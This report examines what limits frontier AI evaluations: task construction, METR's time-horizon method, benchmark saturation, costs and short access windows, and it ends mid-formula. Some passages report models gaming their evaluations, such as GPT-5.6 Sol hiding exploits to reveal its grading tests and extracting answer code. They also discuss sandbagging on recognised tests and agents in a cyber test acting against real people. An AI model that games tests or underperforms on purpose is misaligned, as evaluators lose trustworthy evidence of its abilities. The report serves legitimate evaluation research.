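# What Limits the Capacity of Frontier AI Evaluations: Test Materials, Throughput, Evaluators and Funding

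## What an evaluation involves and what capacity means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a frontier AI evaluation is the work of finding out what such a model can do and how it behaves. In this report, "evaluation" covers the whole process, which consists of the tasks, the model's setup, the runs (a run is one attempt by the model at one task), the scoring and the interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls the whole process an assessment and uses "evaluation" for a single structured test. Most frontier AI evaluations look for abilities that could lead to severe harm. The Forum's report on common practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that proceeds without people.

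Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds in advance. These are abilities that would make a model too dangerous to deploy without extra protection. If a new model is below the threshold, the developer can release it with its ordinary safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, some frameworks require stronger safeguards, and others require a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

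The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. The quickest is to compare it with an older model that was safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it probably adds no biological danger. When the new model is stronger, as is usual at the frontier, evaluators can look for a bottleneck, a skill without which the harm cannot happen, and test whether the model supplies it. Laboratory technique may be such a skill for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. Failing that, evaluators simulate a large part of the threat, for instance by having novices attempt a stand-in task with and without the model.

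Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has set one of its thresholds at AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not reached this threshold, and it invited METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to examine the claim. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The underlying measurement was that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both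 ranges include values above and below a doubling, so the measurement alone doesn't show whether the stronger safeguards are due.

### Who evaluates

Companies that build AI models do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A developer has the model first and can test it during training, when there is still time to change it. Before the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI combined large-scale automated tests with red teaming, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards. Internal testing creates a conflict of interest, because the company evaluating the model also wants to sell it.

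Third-party evaluators are organisations other than the developer. METR appears most often in the public record. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, and it focuses on what models can do without a person directing each step, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. Apollo Research, which began in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them.

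Governments form the remaining group. The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute dates from November 2023 and that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so how much it can test depends a good deal on companies' goodwill.

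### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because METR completed every step and still did not get the number it wanted.

An evaluation starts with choosing a danger and working out how a model could cause it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, calls this risk modelling and notes that it often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. This step depends mainly on people who know the field. In this case the danger was loss of control over AI, and one question was whether the model could fully automate AI research, which OpenAI's framework covers in its "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

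Then someone has to build tasks that serve as proxies for the dangerous activity, since nobody can safely test the harm itself. METR used its existing suite, a fixed set of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person needs. The scarce resources at this step are the time of experts, who write and attempt the tasks, and the money to pay them. The same suite can be used for many models, so most of this expense comes before any particular evaluation begins. The AI Security Institute also reviews its experiments and draft reports before it receives the model, because there is little time for quality control afterwards.

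Evaluators next need access to the model, which only the developer can provide unless anyone can download it. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Evaluators want versions with the safeguards off because a refusal and an inability look the same in the score.

Elicitation is the work of getting the model to show its full ability. It relies mainly on a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps during a run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then move to a separate, larger test set. The sets are kept separate because tuning the setup on the test tasks would overstate the model's ability. Elicitation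 takes engineers' time, while running the full suite takes mainly computing. METR launches six runs for each task, about 1,000 in all.

After that, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to re-score them. In GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, METR found more cheating than it had seen in any public model on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

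The results were then hard to interpret because they depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR reports results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which it predicts that the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), 71 hours when it excluded the runs with cheating (13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model fell below the Critical threshold, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

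Publication also takes senior staff time and sometimes reduces the evaluator's independence. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to go from first access to final analysis.

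### Why failures alone do not rule out a danger

One genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on what the model can do. Releasing a model without extra safeguards requires an upper bound, a level of ability that the evidence shows the model does not exceed. Failed runs alone do not establish one, because a model can fail through poor tools, a clumsy prompt or too little compute. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test that at first understated GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. The model initially succeeded 5% of the time. When another team gave it a better scaffold, it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and every time when it could try repeatedly.

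An upper bound therefore requires tasks hard enough for the model to fail, and good reason to think that it failed for want of ability. The need for hard tasks follows from the arithmetic of the time horizon. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon (when t equals h, p is one half). Each success pulls the estimate of h up and each failure pulls it down. If the model solves every task, nothing pulls it down: a larger h always fits the data better, and the estimate has no ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR's tasks range from a few seconds of human work to many hours for this reason, so that the same suite can compare GPT-2, whose limit was about two seconds, with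 GPT-5, at around three hours.

A handful of failures on the longest tasks narrows an estimate only a little. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval that ran up to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not believe the model could reach the upper figure, but it had too few long tasks to rule that out. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the intervals for recent models narrowed markedly (METR, 2026).

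Researchers disagree about whether elicitation can ever be good enough. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because no method exists to tell whether testers have elicited everything the model can do, and because a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose. They make an exception in principle for misuse by people, where evaluators need only be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. METR works to a looser standard. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used the past trend and its experience with earlier systems to try to bound the capabilities that OpenAI might reach over the following six months, then asked whether even that level would be enough for the threats in question. This approach seems defensible while the margin for error is wide, but Barnett and Thiergart's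 objection becomes much harder to set aside as models get close to the level those threats require.

### Capacity, volume and validity

Throughput is the number of evaluations that an organisation completes in a given period. This number can mislead because evaluations differ in length and depth. METR lists nine model evaluation reports for 2025 and only two for 2026 up to late September, but during 2026 it also carried out two longer risk assessment exercises, each spread over two or three months. The AI Security Institute planned its testing in tiers, from automated checks that take one to two weeks, including the report, to expert red teaming and human studies that can take several weeks. An organisation could double its throughput by running only the automated checks, but it would learn less about each model.

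Capacity therefore means the highest throughput an organisation can sustain while its results stay reliable enough to inform a decision. The binding constraint is the resource that currently limits capacity, so only adding more of that resource raises output. Suppose an evaluator has enough computing for 20 evaluations a year, enough engineers for 12 and enough reviewers for 6. It can complete 6. Doubling the computing budget would change nothing, but hiring reviewers would help until the total reached 12, when engineers would become the constraint. Real limits are less rigid, since software that flags suspicious runs saves reviewers some hours, but an evaluator who misjudges the constraint will still spend money without testing more.

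Some limits affect how many models an evaluator can test in time. METR says its limited capacity leads it to skip some releases, and in spring 2026 it had no published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Lack of access, rather than money or staff, can also prevent testing. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release because no organisation outside the US had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The same article cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back further models until US authorities had tested them. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The need for secure infrastructure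 can also limit testing. After AI agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most evaluation activity only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Other limits affect validity, meaning whether the result still reflects the model's ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the model, the staff and the completed runs, but got three incompatible answers. More runs on the same tasks would have brought more of the same cheating. Validity also suffers when a suite is saturated, meaning that the best models solve most of it and it no longer shows how able they are. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite. A team with a saturated suite may have spare engineers and money, and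 may test every new model within a week of release, but still learn only that each model's ability is above the range the suite can measure. Despite its high throughput, the team's capacity to rule out a danger is close to zero.

The problem remained in late 2026. The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR responded with more open-ended tasks and with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

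## Building tasks that are hard enough

To build a task that takes an expert several days, someone has to think of the problem, describe it precisely, set up the computer system where the model will attempt it, write a program that recognises a correct answer, check everything for mistakes, time people doing it, and keep it out of the training data of later models. METR's time horizon suite shows how much work this takes and how quickly the tasks become too easy for newer models.

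### How a task gets made

The idea for a task has to involve work whose parts depend on one another. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people, or many copies of a model, could do them side by side. It treats them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. This rules out the easiest way to lengthen a suite's tasks, stringing existing ones together. The author has to know a field well enough to find a problem that would occupy a colleague for days and still have an answer that someone can check.

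The written instructions have to make the task fair to someone who has never seen the project. A working programmer relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the code, which neither the model nor a hired tester has. METR therefore writes self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Such tasks are tidier than most paid work. In follow-up research, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it scored their work holistically than when a program scored it.

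A task's author creates the environment, which is the files, software and tools available during a run, and writes the scoring program. The program must accept every correct solution, including ones the author did not think of, and reject shortcuts. Such a program is easier to write when the goal is to make code run faster than when it is to choose a good research direction. In the technical fields that METR's suite covers, a program can usually do the scoring. The suite's tasks come from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of shorter software problems.

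Many errors still get through. When METR revised the suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated another 53, or 40% of the suite in total. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, and scoring that a model could satisfy without doing the work. Such errors matter most in the hardest tasks, because a task whose scoring program rejects correct answers looks just like one that no model can do. Lawrence Chan, then a METR researcher, wrote in early 2026 that the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks in the suite. If three of those dozen were broken, a quarter of the tasks that seemed to show a limit on the models' ability would be no evidence of one.

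A human baseline is a measured attempt by a skilled person at the same task as the model. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take 4 hours and 9 hours, the geometric mean is 6 hours (the square root of 4 × 9), while the ordinary average is 6.5. Because people's times vary so much, ordinary averages would have made METR's task lengths about 25% longer.

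Few people have the time or patience for the longest tasks. METR's January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only 5 of them and relies on estimates for the other 26. In the earlier version, it had measured times for 6 of 14.

Keeping a finished task secret helps protect it from contamination. Contamination means that test items, or close variants, have got into a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites documented cases in GPT-4 and Llama 2. METR keeps tasks private, and when it tests an open-weight model hosted by another company, it looks for a provider that retains no data from the runs.

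The length of the task sets the minimum expert time for two of these steps. A tester who checks a 32-hour task by completing it needs about 32 hours, and two successful baselines take 64 more, for a total of 96 hours, compared with 24 for an eight-hour task. Developing the idea, instructions, environment and scoring program takes additional hours, which depend less on task length than on how much existing code and data the author can reuse.

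### Why a few long tasks decide the result

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon so that evaluators could express a model's ability in units of human work. The logistic curve behind it is easier to follow when written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (ln h − ln t)

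As before, p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β. If β is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 3-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task, 33% on a 24-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task.

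METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends as the more useful figure for deciding how much work to give a model without review. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all very short, and could be changed by a few broken ones.

Only the tasks a model fails can limit how high its estimate goes, so the longest tasks mattered most when METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. With 31 long tasks instead of 14, the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. All 73 added tasks came from HCAST. METR had left them out of its original study, and they later passed its quality checks. METR therefore made this improvement largely with tasks that were already well advanced, and other evaluators may not have similar tasks to draw on.

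The improvement did not last long. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February 2026, succeeded on more than 80% of the suite. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours.

A small example shows how such a wide interval arises. Suppose a suite has five 16-hour tasks, β is 1, and results on different tasks are independent. A model with a 12-hour horizon has a 43% chance of solving each task, and a model with a 60-hour horizon has a 79% chance. The first model would solve exactly three tasks 26% of the time and the second 22% of the time, so a score of three hardly distinguishes them. With 50 such tasks, their expected scores would be about 21 and 39, and chance would rarely make their actual scores similar.

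Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because another run of a task that the model always solves adds almost no information. METR runs each task six times, and the results tend to be the same. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

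METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite already "nearly saturated". In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the time horizon chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Any higher figure from that suite is therefore best read as "probably more than 16 hours", with little weight given to the exact number.

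The confidence intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human time for each task, which METR treats as exactly known although it may rest on one or two people or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the intervals widened by 14%. This modest increase assumes that the errors on different tasks partly cancel out. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. The true horizon behind an estimate of 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

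METR's task times may be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, since the people it hires know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day. But METR leaves out failed attempts, which shortens the times. If one person finishes in 6 hours and another gives up after 10, the recorded length is 6 hours, even though the second attempt suggests the task can take more than 10. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excluded them because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. Resolving this will require better baselines on long tasks.

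METR has played down how often its baseliners succeeded, on the grounds that they had little incentive to finish long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives the human failures more weight. It argues that a fixed success rate such as 50% is a poor standard when people also become less reliable on longer tasks, and that even imperfect human data make a better comparison. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict when models will match people. It matters less for ruling out a danger, because an attacker or an automated research system can try again after a failure.

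Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He used item-response theory, which infers each task's difficulty from which models solve it. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than the standard fit did. He recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as suites add longer tasks, for which nobody yet knows whether the linear trend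 continues.

Choices of analysis method and tasks matter more as models solve more of a suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The January revision of the suite had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. The trend has been more stable than the individual figures. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though he could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

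METR has since added much longer tasks in its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues. According to The Information's account of the results, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A working week is well beyond the old 16-hour limit, so the new tasks have restored some ability to tell strong models apart. However, the lengths of the added tasks are again estimates, and at that rate of doubling, frontier models would go from a 40-hour horizon to a 160-hour one in a little over seven months.

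### The cost of longer tasks and the time they take

Chan worked out what a further extension would cost if METR kept to its standard of timing people. He assumed 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two baselines per task:

50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours

He estimated that the baselines would cost upwards of a million dollars, before paying anyone to write the tasks. That is a little over $310 for each of the 3,200 hours, which is high for wages alone, but the budget presumably also has to cover recruitment and unsuccessful attempts. The 3,200 hours include only attempts that produce a usable time. If one attempt in three failed, and the failures took as long as the successes, the total would rise to 4,800 hours.

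Baselining costs grow in proportion to task length, so moving from 32-hour to 64-hour tasks doubles the baselining hours for the same number of tasks. An evaluator could reduce the cost by timing one person instead of two, or by timing people on only some of the tasks, as METR has in effect done for its longest ones. But saving money this way introduces the systematic error that ErnestScribbler describes.

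Money also does not eliminate the delay. The 100 attempts in Chan's example add up to 400 eight-hour working days. A team that could find 100 suitable people at once might finish in a week. With ten people, each would need 40 working days, or eight weeks, and people with the right skills usually have other jobs. The earlier steps have to happen in order, because timing people on a task is not useful while its instructions or scoring may still change.

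Models improve in the meantime. If the horizon of the best model is h when work starts, the work takes T months and horizons double every D months, then the best model's horizon on completion is

h × 2^(T/D)

Suppose horizons double every four months, and a team starts building 32-hour tasks when the best model has a 12-hour horizon. If the work takes eight months, the best model has a 48-hour horizon when the suite is ready. With β equal to 1, it solves 60% of the new tasks at the first attempt, so tasks meant to be well above the frontier are slightly below it. To stay one doubling ahead, the team would have needed 96-hour tasks from the start, which would have required three times the baselining hours and probably taken longer to build.

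METR's own record comes close to this. It released the expanded suite at the end of January 2026 and called it nearly saturated in the February progress report. The November tasks came almost ten months after the January release. If the frontier horizon doubles every four months, it grows five- to sixfold in ten months. Older tests lasted only a little longer. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that cost about $100,000, was extremely hard for models in early 2024 and was saturated barely a year later. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, an earlier language test on which models passed the human score within 18 months. Chan expects that by the middle of 2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or before will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

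In cybersecurity, the raw material for tasks can cost more than the people. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would need to buy information about such flaws on the market where hackers sell them. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, several times Chan's minimum for baselining 50 long tasks.

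Unlike ordinary tasks, those vulnerabilities would also lose their value if someone else found them, because the software's maker would fix them and describe them publicly, and later models might be trained on the descriptions. The evaluator would start the same process by reporting a flaw, but keeping it secret would leave the software's users exposed. Even a well-funded team might therefore prefer flaws planted in software that nobody uses, though these are less realistic.

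### A model of how tests wear out

Esposito and Zhang offer a formal account of why evaluators have to keep replacing their tests. They start with the score that a model receives:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (inflation from contamination, for example), and ε is random noise. B is the validity of the benchmark, their word for a test with a set of items. The larger B is, the less the noise matters. Validity comes from the individual items, and each item has a discriminating power, the degree to which it separates one frontier model from another:

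d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

In this formula θ is the difficulty of the item and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal and falls away on either side, because an item that every model solves, or that every model fails, does not tell them apart. The last symbol, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures exposure: how far the item has leaked into training data, or how far developers have tuned their models to that kind of question. At z = 1 the item is worthless. Total validity is the weighted sum over all items, with weights ω for their importance:

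B = Σ ω φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

The paper does not specify a particular φ, so this example uses φ(x) = 1/(1 + x²), with a weight of 1 for every item and no leaks. The suite has six items of difficulty 1, three of difficulty 3 and one of difficulty 5. The cost columns are used in the next step of the argument.

| Frontier capability c | Validity B of the ten items | Cost of a new item at the frontier if cost rises in a straight line | Cost of a new item at the frontier if cost is convex |
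|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.66 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 | 4.40 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| 5 | 1.95 | $10,000 | $32,000 |

As models improve, the unchanged suite loses more than two thirds of its validity, and random noise in the scores becomes 3.4 times as large. More than half of the remaining validity comes from the hardest item. If that item has half leaked (z = 0.5), B drops again, from 1.95 to 1.45.

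Esposito and Zhang then ask what it costs to reverse the loss. They write C(θ) for the lowest cost of producing an item of difficulty θ. Since useful items must be about as difficult as the frontier, a replacement costs roughly C(c). They assume C is convex, meaning each further step in difficulty costs more than the one before. In the example, restoring B to its original level at c = 5 takes about five new items, which would cost $50,000 on the straight line and $160,000 on the convex curve.

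In the last part of the model, a good benchmark helps regulators, customers and rival developers, but its producer captures only a fraction α of that value. If a suite would be worth $300,000 to everyone and cost $100,000 to build, a producer with an α of 0.2 would gain only $60,000, so it would not build the suite. This conclusion is standard economics and requires only that α be less than 1. It fits commercial producers better than nonprofits or government institutes, which may build a suite because others benefit.

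The account of saturation is plausible and matches METR's experience, but φ is of limited use for ruling out a danger because it gives very little weight to an item that every model fails. When c is 1 in the example, the item of difficulty 5 adds only 0.06 to validity. Yet if that item is sound and the models have had a fair chance, consistent failure on it is the evidence needed to show that no model has reached level 5. A suite for setting an upper bound should therefore contain different tasks from a benchmark for ranking models, and its tasks should go further above the frontier than the formula recommends.

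No one has measured z for a real suite in the way the formula requires, and in practice it is hard to separate from c, because a near-perfect score can mean either that models have become more capable or that they have seen the questions. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suggested to Axios that when every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. The formula also treats contamination as a loss of information and puts score inflation into ξ, but it doesn't link the sizes of the two effects.

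The most important untested assumption is that cost is convex in difficulty, and whether it holds depends on the unit of difficulty. For example, the cost of human baselines is linear if θ is the length of a task in hours, since a 64-hour task needs twice the hours of a 32-hour task, but convex if θ counts doublings of length, since the cost then doubles with every step. Esposito and Zhang give θ no unit, so no one can check the assumption as stated. In support, they cite pay data from a hiring platform for experts, which show that harder work earns a higher premium but not how the cost of an item changes with its difficulty.

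If frontier models' time horizons double every four months, as METR's trend suggests, the hours needed to time people on each frontier-level task will double every four months too. The cost of replacing human-timed tasks would therefore rise steeply over time, however difficulty is measured. This reasoning does not apply to tasks whose cost is unrelated to how long a person needs, so the practical question is whether evaluators can find enough of them.

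### Making hard tasks cheaper or longer-lasting

Private item pools limit exposure (z). Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live items secret while publishing the procedures: how the producer chose the items, who wrote them, how it tests for contamination and how close the suite is to saturation. METR already does something similar, with private tasks alongside public results and analysis code. But outsiders cannot look for mistakes in tasks they cannot see, and METR had to change or remove 40% of its original tasks. A sensible compromise would let a few independent reviewers inspect the pool under confidentiality. Secrecy does not stop models from improving (c), however. METR's suite saturated because models became able to do the tasks, which secrecy would not have prevented.

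Evaluators can also pay outsiders for tasks through bounties, and METR has published criteria for the tasks it wants. Bounties can reach specialists whom an evaluator could never employ full time, and they save calendar time because many people can write tasks in parallel. They help least with checking each submission by completing it and with timing people on it, both of which take longer for longer tasks. Authors paid per task also have a reason to make their tasks look harder than they are. Bounties therefore suit evaluators who are short of task ideas more than those who are short of reviewers and people to time.

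Having models write the tasks would reduce the cost, but the evidence so far is discouraging. As part of its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models might do better at producing variants of a task that a person has already designed, or at planting flaws in code, where making the problem can be much easier than solving it. When Canal explained the price of unpublished vulnerabilities, one frontier AI company replied that its model could search the open internet for new ones. Apart from the risk to the software's owners, this approach cannot provide an upper bound on that model's ability, because the tasks would include only vulnerabilities the model was able to find.

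Evaluators can also use unsolved problems, which don't require an author who knows the answer. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, has a section of open ones, and a project called First Proof gathers open problems from mathematicians and gives them to AI systems. No solution can have leaked, because none exists. Once a problem is solved, though, its solution may enter the training data of later models, so each problem gives an uncontaminated result only once. Giving a batch of problems to several models at the same time at least shows how they compare. However, open problems have no human solution time against which to plot model performance. A failure is also hard to interpret when people have failed too, so open problems are a good way to show that a model has a remarkable ability but a poor way to show that it lacks a dangerous one.

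Existing software may be the most promising source of very long tasks. In the MirrorCode benchmark, a model has to rebuild an existing program. This saves the task's author much of the work, because the original program defines the correct behaviour and a scoring program can feed the same inputs to the original and the copy and compare their outputs. Many large programs exist, each representing months or years of human effort, so a longer task need not cost much more to create.

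Few evaluators could pay engineers to rebuild a large program just to get a human baseline, so most would have to estimate how long the task takes people, as METR does for most of its long tasks. Contamination is a greater risk with these tasks than with a private suite, because the source code of many programs is public and a model may have seen it in training. Using obscure or private programs reduces that risk but leaves fewer programs to choose from.

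Rebuilding a program is also an unusually well-defined task. The model never has to decide what is worth building, and it can check its progress against the original at every step. Models are strongest at this kind of work, and METR's November results showed them well behind people on tasks that call for judgment. A model that rebuilds a program representing a year of work has therefore not shown that it could run a year-long research project. Failure would be more informative, because it would help set an upper bound on a model's abilities. If a model with good tools and an ample budget cannot reproduce a large program whose every output it can check, it probably cannot complete a vaguer project of the same size either.

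## Running the tests: access, elicitation and checking the results

Checking that a model failed because it lacked the ability, rather than because of poor tools or a broken test, takes much longer than running the tests. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in a time horizon evaluation should take about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

### Where the time goes

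The runs are quick because they are independent, so many can run at the same time. The other steps need people and mostly have to happen in order. When a model is not yet public, METR's engineers set up controls on who can use it and deal with the quirks of an unfamiliar interface. They start the large batch of runs only after tuning the scaffold, and they often have to restart it because the software that manages it breaks or a task turns out to need repair. Afterwards, staff look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

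METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, gives the dates of one such evaluation. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and a second version on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final, and a day later that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. The main results all date from after this warning, and METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR therefore had access for eight days before it could start the runs behind its main results, and it took about two more days to complete those runs, do the first checks and write a draft.

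The eight days were still useful. METR's staff read many of the early version's failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model didn't have. Without those tasks, the final model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main result because reviewing only failures is almost bound to raise the estimate.

METR also spent part of the time waiting for answers from OpenAI. It sent a list of questions on 5 November and received replies to the most critical ones five days later. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It would otherwise have needed more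 testing, so the evaluation's conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's word.

If the runs take one day of a ten-day evaluation, faster computing can save at most that day. This assumes that the developer doesn't limit how much the evaluator can run the model, but developers often do before a release.

### Short windows and shared connections

Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Testers also often share a single connection to the model, and the developer limits how many tokens can pass through it. Published cases confirm that testing periods are short, though they don't show a steady decline. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet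 4.5. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and used five tasks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities. Evaluators can use existing benchmarks and simple prompts in that time, but they can rarely design a new test, build a scaffold for it or repeat a test that failed. With a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may end up too different from the one released.

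The effect of a token limit is a matter of arithmetic. The number of runs that fit in a window is

N = r × m / b

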